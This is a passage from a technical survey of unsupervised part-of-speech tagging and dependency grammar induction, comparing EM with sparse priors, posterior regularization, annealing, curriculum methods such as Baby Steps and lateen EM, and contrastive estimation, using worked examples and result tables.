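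Spitkovsky and colleagues also ran Viterbi training from the gold-tree parameters on the real corpus. It too moved away from those parameters, but it lost at most 3.7 points of accuracy, compared with up to 19.1 for ordinary EM. The model and starting point were the same, so the difference came from what the two procedures maximize and how they search. Viterbi training uses only the best tree for each sentence, so the many implausible trees of a long sentence cannot add up, which fits their explanation of EM's losses.

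## Do sparse priors and smaller models recover the intended tags?

A mild change to the objective is to keep the likelihood and add a preference for some models over others. Most words have only one part of speech, but EM tends to give common words some probability in every state. Several groups therefore favored models that use few combinations of word and tag, or of neighboring tags.

### The Dirichlet prior

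A prior is a probability distribution over a model's parameters that the researcher chooses before training. By Bayes' rule, the probability of the parameters given the text is proportional to the likelihood times the prior:

log P(θ | x) = log P(x | θ) + log P(θ) + constant

The usual prior for K probabilities that add up to one, such as the emission probabilities of a state, is the symmetric Dirichlet distribution:

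P(θ) ∝ ∏ₖ θₖ^(α − 1)

The number α is called the concentration. When α = 1, the exponent is zero and the prior is flat. When α is above 1, the prior favors even distributions. When α is below 1, the exponent is negative, so the density grows as any θₖ approaches zero. For a state with two words and α = 0.1, a 99-to-1 split has 18 times the density of an even split.

A sparse prior on emissions favors states that emit few words. It affects the number of tags per word only indirectly. Johnson points out that the model has the fewest nonzero emission probabilities when each word belongs to a single state.

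The earlier corpus of *dog* (6 tokens), *eat* (2) and *run* (10), where every split of *run* had the same likelihood, shows the effect. Goldwater and Griffiths (2007), in *A Fully Bayesian Approach to Unsupervised Part-of-Speech Tagging*, average over all parameter values instead of choosing one. Under this average, the probability that a tag emits a word, given the tags of all the other tokens, is

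(n(tag, word) + β) / (n(tag) + Wβ)

where n counts the other tokens, W is the number of words the tag may emit, and β is the concentration of the emission prior. Suppose nine of the ten *run* tokens are verbs and the prior on the tags themselves is flat. With β = 1, the odds that the tenth is also a verb are 11 to 1, and with β = 0.1 they are 86 to 1. But if the other nine are nouns, β = 0.1 makes the tenth a noun at 70 to 1. The prior pushes *run* toward a single tag without determining which.

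Gibbs sampling repeats this calculation. It starts from random tags and goes through the text, drawing a new tag for each token in proportion to the tag's probability given the current tags of all the other tokens. In the long run, it produces each tag sequence in proportion to the sequence's probability given the words.

### Variational Bayes next to EM

Johnson tried Gibbs sampling and also variational Bayes, which approximates the joint distribution over tags and parameters by one that treats the two as independent. Variational Bayes keeps EM's E-step and changes the M-step:

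EM: P(w | t) = E[n(t, w)] / E[n(t)]

Variational Bayes: P(w | t) = f(E[n(t, w)] + α) / f(E[n(t)] + mα), with f(v) = exp(ψ(v))

Here E[n] is an expected count, m is the number of distinct words, and ψ is the digamma function, the derivative of the logarithm of the gamma function. For large v, f(v) is about v − 0.5. For small v, f(v) falls much faster than v, from 0.21 at v = 0.6 to 0.00003 at v = 0.1.

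Suppose a word occurs ten times, and the E-step gives it an expected count of 0.5 in state A and 9.5 in state B. Each state has a total expected count of 1,000, the vocabulary has 1,000 words, and α is 0.1.

| | State A | State B | B relative to A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected count | 0.5 | 9.5 | 19 |
| New probability under EM | 0.00050 | 0.00950 | 19 |
| New probability under variational Bayes | 0.00019 | 0.00828 | 42 |

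If the context favors neither state and the totals stay equal, EM keeps 0.5 occurrences in state A at every iteration. Under variational Bayes, that count drops to 0.23, then 0.04, then below 0.001.

Johnson ran variational Bayes in the same setting as his 50-state EM runs. The runs below use a transition concentration of 0.1, but the choice of this value made little difference.

| Method (emission concentration) | One-to-one accuracy | Many-to-one accuracy | Uncertainty about the tag, given the state (bits) | Entropy of states minus entropy of gold tags (bits) |
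|---|---|---|---|---|
| EM | 40 | 62 | 1.75 | +0.96 |
| Variational Bayes (0.1) | 47 | 50 | 2.39 | −0.50 |
| Variational Bayes (0.0001) | 42 | 60 | 1.86 | +0.91 |
| Gibbs sampling (0.1) | 37 | 51 | 2.35 | +0.85 |

With a concentration of 0.1, variational Bayes scored seven points higher than EM on one-to-one accuracy but twelve points lower on many-to-one accuracy. It left some of the 50 states empty, and the rest varied more in size than the gold tags. Its large states were closer in size to the common tags than EM's were, but a word's state gave 0.64 bits less information about its gold tag than under EM.

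The much smaller concentration of 0.0001 should give a sparser model, yet it gave nearly the same results as EM. The M-step may explain why, though Johnson doesn't discuss this. Its denominator includes mα, where m is the number of distinct words. The Penn Treebank has about 49,000, so α = 0.1 adds about 4,900 to every state's count. That cuts the emission probabilities of a state with 1,000 tokens to about a sixth, but barely affects a state with 100,000, so small states lose words to large ones. With α = 0.0001, the addition is only about 5. If this is right, much of the unevenness came from a penalty on small states rather than a preference for words with few tags.

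The Gibbs figure is hard to interpret because the probability of the sampled tags was still rising when the runs ended. Johnson gave each sampler 50,000 passes through the text, which took about as much computing as 1,000 EM iterations.

### Small corpora and dictionaries

Goldwater and Griffiths had found that the same kind of sampler did far better than EM. They used 24,000 words, a model that conditioned each tag on the previous two, and a dictionary listing every tag each word takes in the treebank. EM tagged 74.5 percent of the words correctly. Averaging over parameters with flat priors gave 83.9 percent, and the best sparse setting gave 86.8 percent.

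About three quarters of the gain therefore came from averaging, without any sparsity. Goldwater and Griffiths explain the benefit with a coin that is equally likely to be fair or biased by an unknown amount. Six heads in ten flips fit a heads probability of 0.6 better than 0.5, so choosing the best-fitting value first leads to the conclusion that the coin is biased. Averaging over all possible biases gives only a 31 percent probability that it is biased, because six heads would be unlikely under most of them.

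Goldwater and Griffiths compared accuracy against gold tags and found that the best setting had a concentration of 0.003 for transitions and 1 for emissions. An emission concentration of 1 expresses no preference for few words per tag. The dictionary had already limited each word's tags. When the sampler estimated the concentrations from the text, accuracy was 85.2 percent with one emission concentration for all tags and 84.4 percent with a separate one for each tag.

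They then removed rare words from the dictionary, so that those words could take any of 17 coarser tags.

| Words the dictionary covers | EM | One emission concentration | One per tag |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 83.2 | 86.0 | 87.3 |
| Those occurring at least 2 times | 70.6 | 76.4 | 79.6 |
| At least 3 times | 65.5 | 71.0 | 65.0 |
| At least 5 times | 59.0 | 64.3 | 59.2 |
| At least 10 times | 50.9 | 58.0 | 49.7 |

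The version with a separate concentration per tag was more flexible, which let it put very rare words into one or two junk states. For every method, shrinking the dictionary lowered accuracy far more than the priors raised it.

Gao and Johnson (2008), in *A comparison of Bayesian estimators for unsupervised Hidden Markov Model POS taggers*, tried to explain why the two earlier papers disagreed about Gibbs sampling. They ran EM, variational Bayes and four Gibbs samplers without a dictionary, on three corpus sizes and with 17 or 50 states. The table gives results for the sampler that both earlier papers used. Each pair of figures lists one-to-one accuracy, then many-to-one accuracy. For the latter, they took the mapping from one half of the corpus and scored it on the other.

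| Corpus and number of states | EM | Variational Bayes | Gibbs sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24,000 words, 17 states | 28 / 47 | 37 / 37 | 39 / 62 |
| 24,000 words, 50 states | 19 / 29 | 24 / 36 | 39 / 58 |
| 120,000 words, 17 states | 35 / 56 | 36 / 36 | 44 / 65 |
| 120,000 words, 50 states | 29 / 44 | 35 / 48 | 43 / 65 |
| Full treebank, 17 states | 43 / 65 | 51 / 64 | 45 / 67 |
| Full treebank, 50 states | 41 / 62 | 46 / 60 | 50 / 61 |

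On small corpora, Gibbs sampling did much better than EM, especially with 50 states, where EM has the most parameters to fit from the least text. On the full treebank, the methods' many-to-one scores differed by only a few points. The prior matters less on a larger corpus because the likelihood term grows while the prior stays the same. Variational Bayes also becomes more accurate as more text narrows the range of plausible parameters. The full-treebank sampler with 50 states was still improving slowly after weeks of running.

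The comparison gives the Bayesian methods a slight advantage, because Gao and Johnson tried eight prior settings for each and reported the best, whereas EM has no prior to tune.

### The smallest grammar that explains the text

Ravi and Knight (2009), in *Minimized Models for Unsupervised Part-of-Speech Tagging*, searched directly for a small model. They used a dictionary, 45 tags and a 24,115-word text like the one Goldwater and Griffiths had used. When each tag depended only on the previous one, EM scored 81.7 percent, so Goldwater and Griffiths's baseline of 74.5 percent was partly the result of a larger model. EM misused rare tags, labeling all 358 tokens of *in* as foreign words and all 517 of *a* as symbols. Its output contained 915 different pairs of neighboring tags, compared with 760 in the gold tagging.

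Ravi and Knight asked which tagging uses the fewest distinct tag pairs, and answered with an integer program, an optimization problem whose variables must be whole numbers. It has one variable, 0 or 1, for each of the following:

- each link between a permitted tag of one word and a permitted tag of the next
- each possible tag pair
- each dictionary entry

The chosen links must form a single path through the text, and a link can be chosen only if its tag pair and dictionary entry are also chosen. The program minimizes the number of chosen tag pairs.

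Their small example is "they can fish . I fish". The intended tags are pronoun, auxiliary, verb, period, pronoun, verb, which use five distinct pairs of adjacent tags. Tagging *can* as a main verb and the first *fish* as a noun, as if they put fish into cans, uses only four, because pronoun–verb then occurs twice. The program therefore returns the wrong tags.

On the real text, the minimum was 459 tag pairs. About 10⁴³⁷⁸ taggings are compatible with the set the program returned, and their accuracy ranges from 50.8 to 90.3 percent, so a small grammar leaves most of the choice open. Ravi and Knight used EM to choose, restricting it to the 459 tag pairs but allowing all the dictionary entries, and accuracy rose from 81.7 to 84.5 percent.

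The larger gain came when they ran EM again with all tag pairs allowed but with the dictionary cut down to the entries that the previous model had kept, which raised accuracy to 91.3 percent. Two more alternations between restricting the grammar and restricting the dictionary brought it to 91.6, and training the final model on the whole treebank brought it to 92.3. The initial minimization had removed many good tag pairs along with the bad ones. In the resulting tagging, 94 percent of the pairs were also in the gold tagging, but they covered only 57 percent of the gold pairs. The later rounds recovered some of the missing ones. So the small grammar helped mainly by cleaning the dictionary, which Banko and Moore had done using tag frequencies from annotated text.

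The exact method does not scale well. In *Fast, Greedy Model Minimization for Unsupervised Tagging* (2010), Ravi, Vaswani and colleagues called the integer program intractable for practical purposes and replaced it with a two-stage greedy approximation.

### Constraining the posterior

The Dirichlet prior favors tags with few words, but the noun tag has many. Before their comparison on five languages, Graça, Ganchev and colleagues argued in *Posterior vs. Parameter Sparsity in Latent Variable Models* that this prior "goes in the wrong direction". They wanted each word to have few tags, however many words a tag has, and they put that preference on the posterior instead of the parameters.

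Their method, posterior regularization, changes EM's E-step. It replaces the posterior p(z | x) with a nearby distribution q that satisfies a constraint, or violates it at a cost. The M-step then uses counts from q. For tags, q minimizes

KL(q ‖ p) + σ · Σ over words w and tags t of [ maxᵢ q(the i-th occurrence of w has tag t) ]

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far q is from p, and σ sets the strength of the penalty. For each word, the sum is the measure of tag spread described earlier. Once a tag has some probability at one occurrence of a word, giving it up to that probability at the word's other occurrences adds nothing to the penalty.

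Suppose a word has ten independent occurrences. Nine have a posterior of 0.9 noun and 0.1 verb, and the tenth has 0.3 noun and 0.7 verb. The spread, which adds up each tag's highest probability, is 0.9 + 0.7 = 1.6. With σ = 2, the minimization lowers the tenth occurrence's verb probability from 0.7 to 0.24 and the other nine's noun probability from 0.9 to 0.88, so the spread falls to 1.12. If the context had made the tenth a verb with probability 0.99, that probability would have fallen only to 0.93. The penalty therefore suppresses weakly supported tags but lets a word like *run* keep two.

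Graça and colleagues compared this with EM and with Johnson's variational Bayes on three languages, using as many states as gold tags and no dictionary. The scores are again one-to-one / many-to-one accuracy, averaged over random starts.

| Method | Portuguese | Bulgarian | English, 17 tags |
|---|---|---|---|
| EM | 40.4 / 64.0 | 42.0 / 59.4 | 46.4 / 67.5 |
| Variational Bayes (0.1) | 51.1 / 60.4 | 46.4 / 54.9 | 52.8 / 68.2 |
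| Posterior regularization (σ = 32) | 43.2 / 69.2 | 48.7 / 66.0 | 49.5 / 70.2 |

Posterior regularization improved on EM under both scores in all three languages. Variational Bayes had better one-to-one accuracy than posterior regularization in Portuguese and English because its state sizes were closer to those of the gold tags, but its states were the least informative about the gold tags of any method. Graça and colleagues gave the states to a supervised tagger as extra features. The variational Bayes states were always less useful than the EM states, and they stopped helping when the tagger had more labeled sentences.

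*Sparsity in Dependency Grammar Induction* (Gillenwater, Ganchev and colleagues, 2010) applies the same technique to dependency trees, penalizing the number of distinct pairs of head tag and dependent tag that the DMV uses. Some such limit is useful because even a sequence of determiner, adjective, noun and verb has 30 possible dependency trees (Gillenwater, Ganchev and colleagues, 2011, *Posterior Sparsity in Unsupervised Dependency Parsing*). On English sentences of at most ten words, with gold tags as input, the penalty raised attachment accuracy from 45.8 to 62.1 percent, while a sparse Dirichlet prior reached 46.4 percent. That prior favors few dependent tags for every head, although verbs take many kinds of dependents and determiners take almost none.

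Part of the gain came from determiners, which EM often made the heads of their nouns. Since some nouns have no determiner, the grammar then needs verb–determiner, determiner–noun and verb–noun pairs. With the noun as head, it needs only verb–noun and noun–determiner pairs.

Gillenwater and colleagues used the English trees to choose the penalty strength, then applied it unchanged to eleven other languages. Across all twelve languages, the penalty raised accuracy by 6.0 points on average, compared with 1.6 for the Dirichlet prior. Accuracy rose from 40.3 to 61.1 percent for Spanish but fell by two to six points for Danish, Dutch and Slovene.

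### Correction or linguistic knowledge?

These methods change the objective, but the results suggest that they help by adding a fact about language, not by repairing a general fault in likelihood, because it matters which quantity is made sparse. Graça and colleagues found that variational Bayes and posterior regularization reached similar tag spreads, but variational Bayes lost information about the gold tags while posterior regularization gained some. The useful choice, few tags per word instead of few words per tag, came from knowing how parts of speech work.

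A fixed prior also has less influence as the corpus grows. Goldwater and Griffiths note that with unlimited text their model and EM would make identical predictions. Such a prior would therefore not remove the approximation error that Liang and Klein describe.

A sparsity penalty adds little linguistic knowledge, since it names no particular word or tag, and more specific knowledge improved accuracy more. When Graça and colleagues gave EM a list of function words and punctuation with their tags, its many-to-one accuracy rose by 8.5 points in Portuguese, 18.5 in Bulgarian and 9.2 in English, compared with 5.2, 6.6 and 2.7 points from the tag-sparsity penalty alone. Gillenwater and colleagues also needed some annotated trees to decide how strong to make their sparsity penalty, because the likelihood of held-out text was a poor guide to the best strength.

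## Can the starting point and the order of training steer EM to better structure?

EM climbs to a nearby peak of the likelihood, so another option is to keep the objective and change where EM starts, which sentences it trains on first, or when it stops. Elworthy had shown that a good starting point helps a tagger a lot, but his best ones came from hand-tagged text. Later researchers looked for good starting points that needed little or no annotation.

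### Estimating tag probabilities before EM

In *EM Can Find Pretty Good HMM POS-Taggers (When Given a Good Start)*, Goldberg, Adler and Elhadad (2008) wanted to build a tagger for Hebrew. They had a good dictionary, 40 million words of untagged news and parliamentary text, and very little tagged text. Hebrew is harder to tag than English. Their corpus had about 3,560 distinct tags, and each word had an average of 2.7 possible tags, compared with 1.4 in English.

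Before running EM, they estimated how often each word takes each of its permitted tags. They alternated between two averages, where c is a context, such as the words on either side of a gap:

P(t | c) ∝ Σ_w P(t | w) · P(w | c)

P(t | w) ∝ Σ_c P(t | c) · P(c | w), for the tags t that the dictionary allows

P(w | c) and P(c | w), the probabilities of a word given its context and of a context given the word, come from counts in raw text, so only the dictionary contributes information about tags. All of a word's permitted tags can be equally likely at first. Suppose *run*, which can be a noun or a verb, appears between *the* and *of* a quarter of the time and between *to* and *a* the rest of the time. In the first context, half the words are *run* and half are *dog*, which can only be a noun. In the second, a fifth are *run* and the rest are *eat*, which can only be a verb. The probability that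 *run* is a verb rises from 0.50 to 0.74 after one round and to 0.80 after two.

For English, Goldberg and colleagues ran eight rounds and used the result as the starting point for EM. The table shows accuracy with 17 tags on a 24,000-word test text. Both taggers could use word endings to predict possible tags for words missing from the smaller dictionaries.

| Words in the dictionary | EM from equal probabilities | EM from the estimated probabilities |
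|---|---|---|
| 49,206 (all) | 88.7 | 93.3 |
| 2,141 | 83.4 | 88.5 |
| 1,249 | 81.6 | 86.4 |

With the full dictionary, giving each word its most probable tag under the estimate scored 89.9 percent without any EM, more than EM achieved when it started from equal probabilities. But the dictionary came from the treebank, and Goldberg and colleagues corrected its entries for the 20 most frequent words by hand.

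For Hebrew, they added evidence from inflection. One Hebrew word form can mean "boy" or "gave birth", so they compared how often "boys" and "the boy" occur with how often "she gave birth" and "they gave birth" do. Together with the context estimates, this raised EM's accuracy on the full tag set from 85.5 to 88.0 percent. Adding hand-written rules, such as one that mostly forbids two verbs in a row, lowered accuracy from 88.0 to 87.1 percent, and about 5 percent of the sentences in the corpus broke the rules. Using transition probabilities from 10,000 annotated words instead raised accuracy to 89.4 percent.

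Goldberg and colleagues concluded that learning a good tagger is mainly a search problem. Their tagging accuracies alone don't establish this, because a better starting point could also lead EM to a peak that gives better tags but has the same or lower likelihood.

### Starting from short links

Klein and Manning chose a starting point for the DMV that favors short links. They guessed a posterior over trees and began with an M-step, rather than setting the model's probabilities directly. In this "harmonic" guess, every word takes the same expected number of dependents, and its chance of taking a particular word is inversely proportional to the distance between them plus a constant. With a constant of 1, an adjacent word gets twice the weight of a word three places away. ROOT takes each word with equal probability.

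The table gives attachment accuracy on sentences of at most ten words, with treebank tags as input.

| Language | Random trees | Every word attached to its neighbor | DMV |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 30.1 | 33.6 | 43.2 |
| German | 21.8 | 32.6 | 36.3 |
| Chinese | 35.9 | 30.2 | 42.5 |

Klein and Manning believed their system was the first published one to beat the neighbor baseline on English. The model differed from the English gold trees most often by making the determiner the head of its noun phrase, an analysis that many linguists also defend. When they changed the gold trees to do the same, accuracy rose to 55.7 percent.

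They did not report results from other starting points. *Lateen EM* (Spitkovsky, Alshawi and Jurafsky, 2011) later compared the harmonic start with a uniform one on 23 data sets covering 19 languages, training the DMV on sentences of up to 15 words and testing it on sentences of every length. Average accuracy was 37.0 percent from the harmonic start and 27.3 percent from the uniform one. The harmonic start raised accuracy from 18.0 to 38.1 percent on English and from 13.8 to 58.5 percent on Catalan.

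But the uniform start was better on seven of the 23 data sets. On the 2006 Chinese data it scored 63.6 percent against 49.4 for the harmonic start, and on the 2007 Turkish data 48.8 against 28.3. A preference for short links in both directions helps with many languages and hurts with others. Someone without a treebank can't tell in advance whether it will help with their language.

### Deterministic annealing

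If bad starting points are the trouble, a search that hardly depends on its starting point should help. Smith and Eisner (2004), in *Annealing Techniques for Unsupervised Statistical Language Learning*, tried deterministic annealing, a method from clustering that begins with an easy problem and gradually turns it into the hard one. It changes only EM's E-step. For a hidden structure y, the weight becomes

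q(y) = P(x, y | θ)^β / Σ_y′ P(x, y′ | θ)^β

where β is the inverse of a "temperature". At β near 0, all structures get nearly equal weight whatever the parameters are. At β = 1 the formula is the ordinary posterior, and as β goes to infinity, all the weight moves to the single best structure, as in Viterbi training. For "dogs run", the tagging noun–verb was about 11.7 times as probable as noun–noun. It gets a weight of 0.56 at β = 0.1, 0.77 at β = 0.5 and 0.92 at β = 1. The forward-backward and inside-outside algorithms still work once every probability in the model is raised to the power β.

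The quantity being maximized at each β is

F = (1/β) · H(q) + Σ_y q(y) log P(x, y | θ)

where H(q) is the entropy of the weights. When β is small, the entropy term dominates, and the function has a single peak. At β = 1, its maximum over q is the log-likelihood. The algorithm runs EM to convergence at a low β, raises β a little, and continues from where it was. The peak it follows is not guaranteed to lead to the global optimum, or even to a better one than EM finds, because a higher peak can appear elsewhere along the way.

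Smith and Eisner first repeated Merialdo's experiment, training a tagger from nearly uniform probabilities on 1.1 million words of *Wall Street Journal* text with a full dictionary. Annealing raised test accuracy from 82.1 to 84.0 percent but took 1,200 E-steps, compared with 279 for EM. It did not raise the likelihood of the training text, which took 9.138 bits per word with annealing and 9.136 with EM. Smith and Eisner suggested that the annealed model overfit less because it left more uncertainty about each tag. When they trained on each tenth of the corpus separately, annealing improved test accuracy in only three of the ten cases, although it improved test likelihood in all ten.

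Smith and Eisner then trained Klein and Manning's constituent-context model, which scores every stretch of a sentence as a phrase or a non-phrase, and their own version, which also considers the stretch's length. Annealing ignores its starting point, so it would discard the random-split trees that had worked well for Klein and Manning. Smith and Eisner devised a "skewed" form of annealing to make use of them. Its E-step multiplies P(x, y | θ)^β by s(y)^(1 − β), where s is the starting guess about the trees, so the guess dominates early on and fades as β approaches 1.

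| Model and starting trees | EM: bits per tag | EM: F1 | Annealing: bits per tag | Annealing: F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, all trees equally likely | 103.165 | 52.3 | 103.154 | 47.1 |
| Original, random splits | 103.195 | 66.7 | 103.165 | 53.6 |
| With length, all trees equally likely | 84.811 | 49.2 | 84.790 | 34.9 |
| With length, random splits | 84.805 | 67.1 | 84.794 | 68.0 |

(The bits are so many because these models generate each tag several times over, and they are not comparable between the two models.)

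As intended, annealing found a higher likelihood than EM in all four cases, but F1 fell in three of them. For each model, the run with the highest likelihood had the worst trees. The differences in likelihood are tiny, but they go against the idea that EM's trees are poor because it fails to reach a high enough likelihood. The one improvement in F1, with the length-aware model and the random-split start, held up when Smith and Eisner trained on ten overlapping subsets of the corpus, each with a tenth left out. Skewed annealing beat EM on all ten, by 0.8 points on average.

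### Annealing a preference about trees

Two years later, Smith and Eisner (2006), in *Annealing Structural Bias in Multilingual Weighted Grammar Induction*, annealed a linguistic preference instead of the entropy of the posterior. Most links in real sentences are short. In their English, Bulgarian and Portuguese data, 95 percent cover four words or fewer. During training they multiplied the DMV's probability for each tree by

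exp(δ · total length of the links)

A negative δ favors short links, and δ = 0 gives the ordinary model. In "Factory payrolls fell in September", the links in the correct tree have a total length of 4. If all four other words depended on *fell*, the total would be 6. With δ = −0.4, that tree's weight is multiplied by exp(−0.8), or 0.45, relative to the correct tree's.

They tried keeping δ fixed, and also starting it between −1 and −0.2 and raising it in small steps, running EM to convergence at each step. The table shows the share of correct links on sentences of at most ten words, not counting the link to ROOT. (It is an F1 score, which here is almost the same as attachment accuracy.)

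| Language | EM | Fixed δ | Annealed δ | δ where annealing stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | 54.4 | 61.3 | 70.0 | 0.4 |
| English | 41.6 | 61.8 | 53.8 | 0.3 |
| Bulgarian | 45.6 | 49.2 | 58.3 | 0.2 |
| Mandarin | 50.0 | 51.1 | 58.0 | 0.2 |
| Turkish | 48.0 | 62.3 | 62.4 | −0.15 |
| Portuguese | 42.3 | 50.4 | 50.2 | −0.1 |

Annealing and fixed δ both beat EM in all six languages. Annealing was clearly better than fixed δ in three languages and clearly worse in English, where Smith and Eisner tried only a few schedules because each took so long.

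None of the six best models came from δ = 0, where the objective is the likelihood. For four languages the best stopping point was past zero, where training favors long links. Smith and Eisner explained that the early stages bias the learner too strongly toward local links, and that δ must go past zero to correct this. The method is therefore somewhere between a better search and a different objective, because if the length preference only guided EM to a good peak of the likelihood, training should have finished at zero.

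A related experiment allowed the learner to break a sentence into several separate trees. Training began with a preference for many small pieces and shifted steadily toward whole trees. This also beat EM in every language, with scores between 56.5 and 68.9. The order of training mattered here, since keeping the preference at one fixed strength did worse than changing it over time in all six languages, by 19 points for Mandarin.

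### Short sentences first

In *From Baby Steps to Leapfrog* (2010), Spitkovsky, Alshawi and Jurafsky trained the DMV on longer and longer sentences, a procedure they called Baby Steps, which needs no preference about trees. A one-word sentence has only one possible tree, with the word attached to ROOT, so training on such sentences has a trivial solution and needs no starting guess. That solution is then the starting point for training with slightly longer sentences, and so on.

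Baby Steps got 39.4 percent of the links right on all the sentences in the *Wall Street Journal* test section, well above Klein and Manning's published scores. A second method, "Less is More", trained only on sentences of up to 15 words. When the same researchers tried this cutoff on 19 languages in *Lateen EM*, accuracy was one point higher on average than with a cutoff of 45, and training took a fifth fewer iterations.

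Without the long sentences, EM maximizes the likelihood of only part of the text, and its solution is generally not a likelihood peak for the whole. Discarding long sentences would be odd if the goal were to predict text, since they contain most of the words, but it makes sense for learning trees because EM had damaged the DMV's trees most on those sentences.

### Viterbi training and lateen EM

Spitkovsky and colleagues had found that Viterbi training gave more accurate parsers than ordinary EM on the *Wall Street Journal*. In *Lateen EM*, they ran 1,840 experiments on the 19 languages, and Viterbi training was on average 4.0 points less accurate than EM. They suspected that most of their settings were unfavorable, because Viterbi training works best on large corpora with long sentences and from a uniform start. Cohen and Smith (2010) had also found uniform starts competitive in *Viterbi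 Training for PCFGs*.

A peak of the likelihood is usually not a peak of the probability of the best trees, which Viterbi training raises instead. Lateen EM, named after a sail that lets a ship zigzag into the wind, uses this to get away from local optima:

1. Run Viterbi training until it converges.
2. Continue from there with ordinary EM until it converges.
3. Return to Viterbi training, again until it converges.
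4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the probability of the best trees stops improving, and keep the model that scored best on it.

On English, one such alternation raised accuracy on the test section from 50.4 to 52.8 percent, while the cross-entropy of the sentences with their best trees fell from 3.69 to 3.59 bits per word. In one run on Italian, three alternations raised accuracy from 41.8 to 56.2 percent. Cross-entropy fell from 3.39 to 3.29 bits per word for the sentences with their best trees and from 3.26 to 3.22 for the sentences alone, so likelihood and accuracy rose together.

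Averaged over all the languages and settings, lateen EM was 5.5 points more accurate than Viterbi training but took 6.5 times as many iterations. When ordinary EM was the main procedure and Viterbi training the secondary one, accuracy did not change. The next table shows average accuracies over the 23 data sets, with training on sentences of up to 15 words.

| Training procedure | Harmonic start | Uniform start |
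|---|---|---|
| Ordinary EM | 37.0 | 27.3 |
| Viterbi training | 30.0 | 33.2 |
| Lateen EM, ending with Viterbi training | 37.1 | 38.2 |

On average, the starting point hardly mattered with lateen EM, which did slightly better from a uniform start than ordinary EM from a harmonic start. Results still varied a great deal between languages. On the 2006 Arabic data, lateen EM from a uniform start lowered accuracy from 20.2 to 16.6 percent, even though it never returns a model with a worse objective than the Viterbi solution it began with.

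A variant used the second objective only to decide when to stop, halting ordinary EM as soon as the probability of the best trees fell. This cut the number of iterations by 30 percent without significantly changing accuracy. For most languages, then, the later iterations of ordinary EM had little effect on accuracy. On the 2006 Dutch data, however, they reduced it from 27.8 percent after 35 iterations to 21.3 percent after 246.

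### A starting model with no bad peaks

Gimpel and Smith (2012), in *Concavity and Initialization for Unsupervised Dependency Parsing*, used a simpler model to find a starting point for the DMV. They chose models whose log-likelihood is concave, meaning that it has no local optimum lower than the global one. The best-known example is IBM Model 1, which matches the words of a sentence to the words of its translation. Each translated word f picks one of the l source words e (or an empty word) with equal probability, and the model learns only the probability t(f | e) of the translation:

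P(f₁ … fₘ | e) ∝ ∏ⱼ Σᵢ t(fⱼ | eᵢ)

Each sum is linear in the unknown probabilities, so its logarithm is concave, and a sum of such logarithms is concave too. But in the DMV, the probability of a tree is a product of many unknown probabilities, so the log-likelihood is not concave in general. The same is true of hidden Markov models and PCFGs.

Gimpel and Smith built concave models of dependency trees and found that these models gave the DMV an effective starting point. Adding linguistic knowledge to the models improved the results further.

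Gimpel and Smith also found some support for searching for higher likelihood. When they trained the DMV from 50 random starting points, the likelihood a run reached had a correlation of 0.63 with its attachment accuracy, compared with the 0.40 Smith had found. Even the higher correlation means that likelihood accounts for only about 40 percent of the variance in accuracy among runs.

### Knowledge in the procedure

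For a given model and text, the likelihood function is the same wherever EM starts, so when the harmonic start raises English accuracy by 20 points, the improvement comes from the researcher's assumption that related words tend to be close together. That assumption is true of many languages, but it is not part of the objective. Goldberg and colleagues saw this as an advantage, arguing that complex linguistic intuitions belong in the starting point because an overgeneralization there is less likely to mislead the learner. But the objective also doesn't keep EM from moving away from a good starting point, as it did with Merialdo's counts from tagged text.

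Baby Steps and lateen EM from a uniform start are harder to describe as linguistic knowledge, because neither favors a particular kind of tree. Baby Steps does well partly because it limits how much EM can learn from the many implausible trees of long sentences, and lateen EM partly because it gives EM a way out of a poor optimum. Some of the gains therefore come from better search, though the DMV already contains a good deal of linguistics in its treebank tags and its account of valence.

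Smith and Eisner also used treebanks to choose settings, selecting the smoothing, starting point, annealing schedule and stopping point with 500 annotated sentences per language. For each language, they also tried choosing among the 18 plain EM models by likelihood on the same sentences, without the annotation. For English, this chose a model with 41.6 percent accuracy, the same as with annotation. For Mandarin, accuracy was 37.2 percent, compared with 50.0 percent when they used annotation. For German, likelihood chose the worst of the 18 models, with 19.8 percent accuracy, compared with 54.4 percent for the model chosen with annotation.

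## What can be maximized instead of likelihood?

Several researchers replaced the likelihood with another quantity that can be computed from plain text, rather than adding a preference to the likelihood or improving the search. Each quantity has a built-in assumption about grammar.

### Contrastive estimation

The probabilities of all possible sentences add up to one, so a model can make the training text more probable only by making other sentences less probable. Likelihood training doesn't specify which ones. In *Contrastive Estimation*, Smith and Eisner (2005) let the researcher choose them. For each training sentence xᵢ, the researcher defines a neighborhood N(xᵢ), which contains the sentence itself and altered versions of it. Training maximizes

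∏ᵢ [ Σ_y P(xᵢ, y) / Σ_{x′ in N(xᵢ)} Σ_y P(x′, y) ]

The numerator is the sentence's ordinary likelihood, and the denominator is the sum of the likelihoods of all sentences in its neighborhood. Each factor is therefore the model's probability of the original sentence, given that the sentence comes from that neighborhood. If the neighborhood contains every possible sentence, the denominator is one and the objective is the likelihood.

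| Neighborhood | Altered sentences | Size for a sentence of n words |
|---|---|---|
| One swap | Two adjacent words exchanged | n |
| One deletion | One word removed | n + 1 |
| Deletion or swap | Both of the above | 2n |
| Stretch deleted | Any run of adjacent words removed | up to n(n + 1)/2 |
| Same length | Every sequence of n words from the vocabulary | vocabulary size to the power n |

Smith and Eisner reasoned that a writer chose a sentence over others that could convey nearly the same meaning with the same words. Swapping two words usually breaks the rules of word order, so a model must represent those rules to prefer the original. Deleting a word can leave a verb without its object, so learning to prefer the original should also teach the model what each kind of word requires.

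Smith explains the problem with using every sentence as the neighborhood. When a learner sees "Coffee can be reheated", it can raise the likelihood by making *coffee* more probable and *granola* less probable. This has nothing to do with syntax, and it lowers the probability of good sentences about granola. If the neighbors contain the same words as the original, the learner can't gain anything this way.

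Smith and Eisner used log-linear models, which give each feature of a tagged sentence a weight and score the sentence by the exponential of the summed weights. An HMM is the special case where the features are transitions and emissions and the weights are log-probabilities. Log-linear models can also use overlapping features, such as a word's last three letters. Turning their scores into probabilities normally requires dividing by a sum over infinitely many sentences. This sum may be infinite, but it cancels in the ratio above. The neighbors share most of their words, so a variant of the forward algorithm can process them together.

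### Three words and their neighbors

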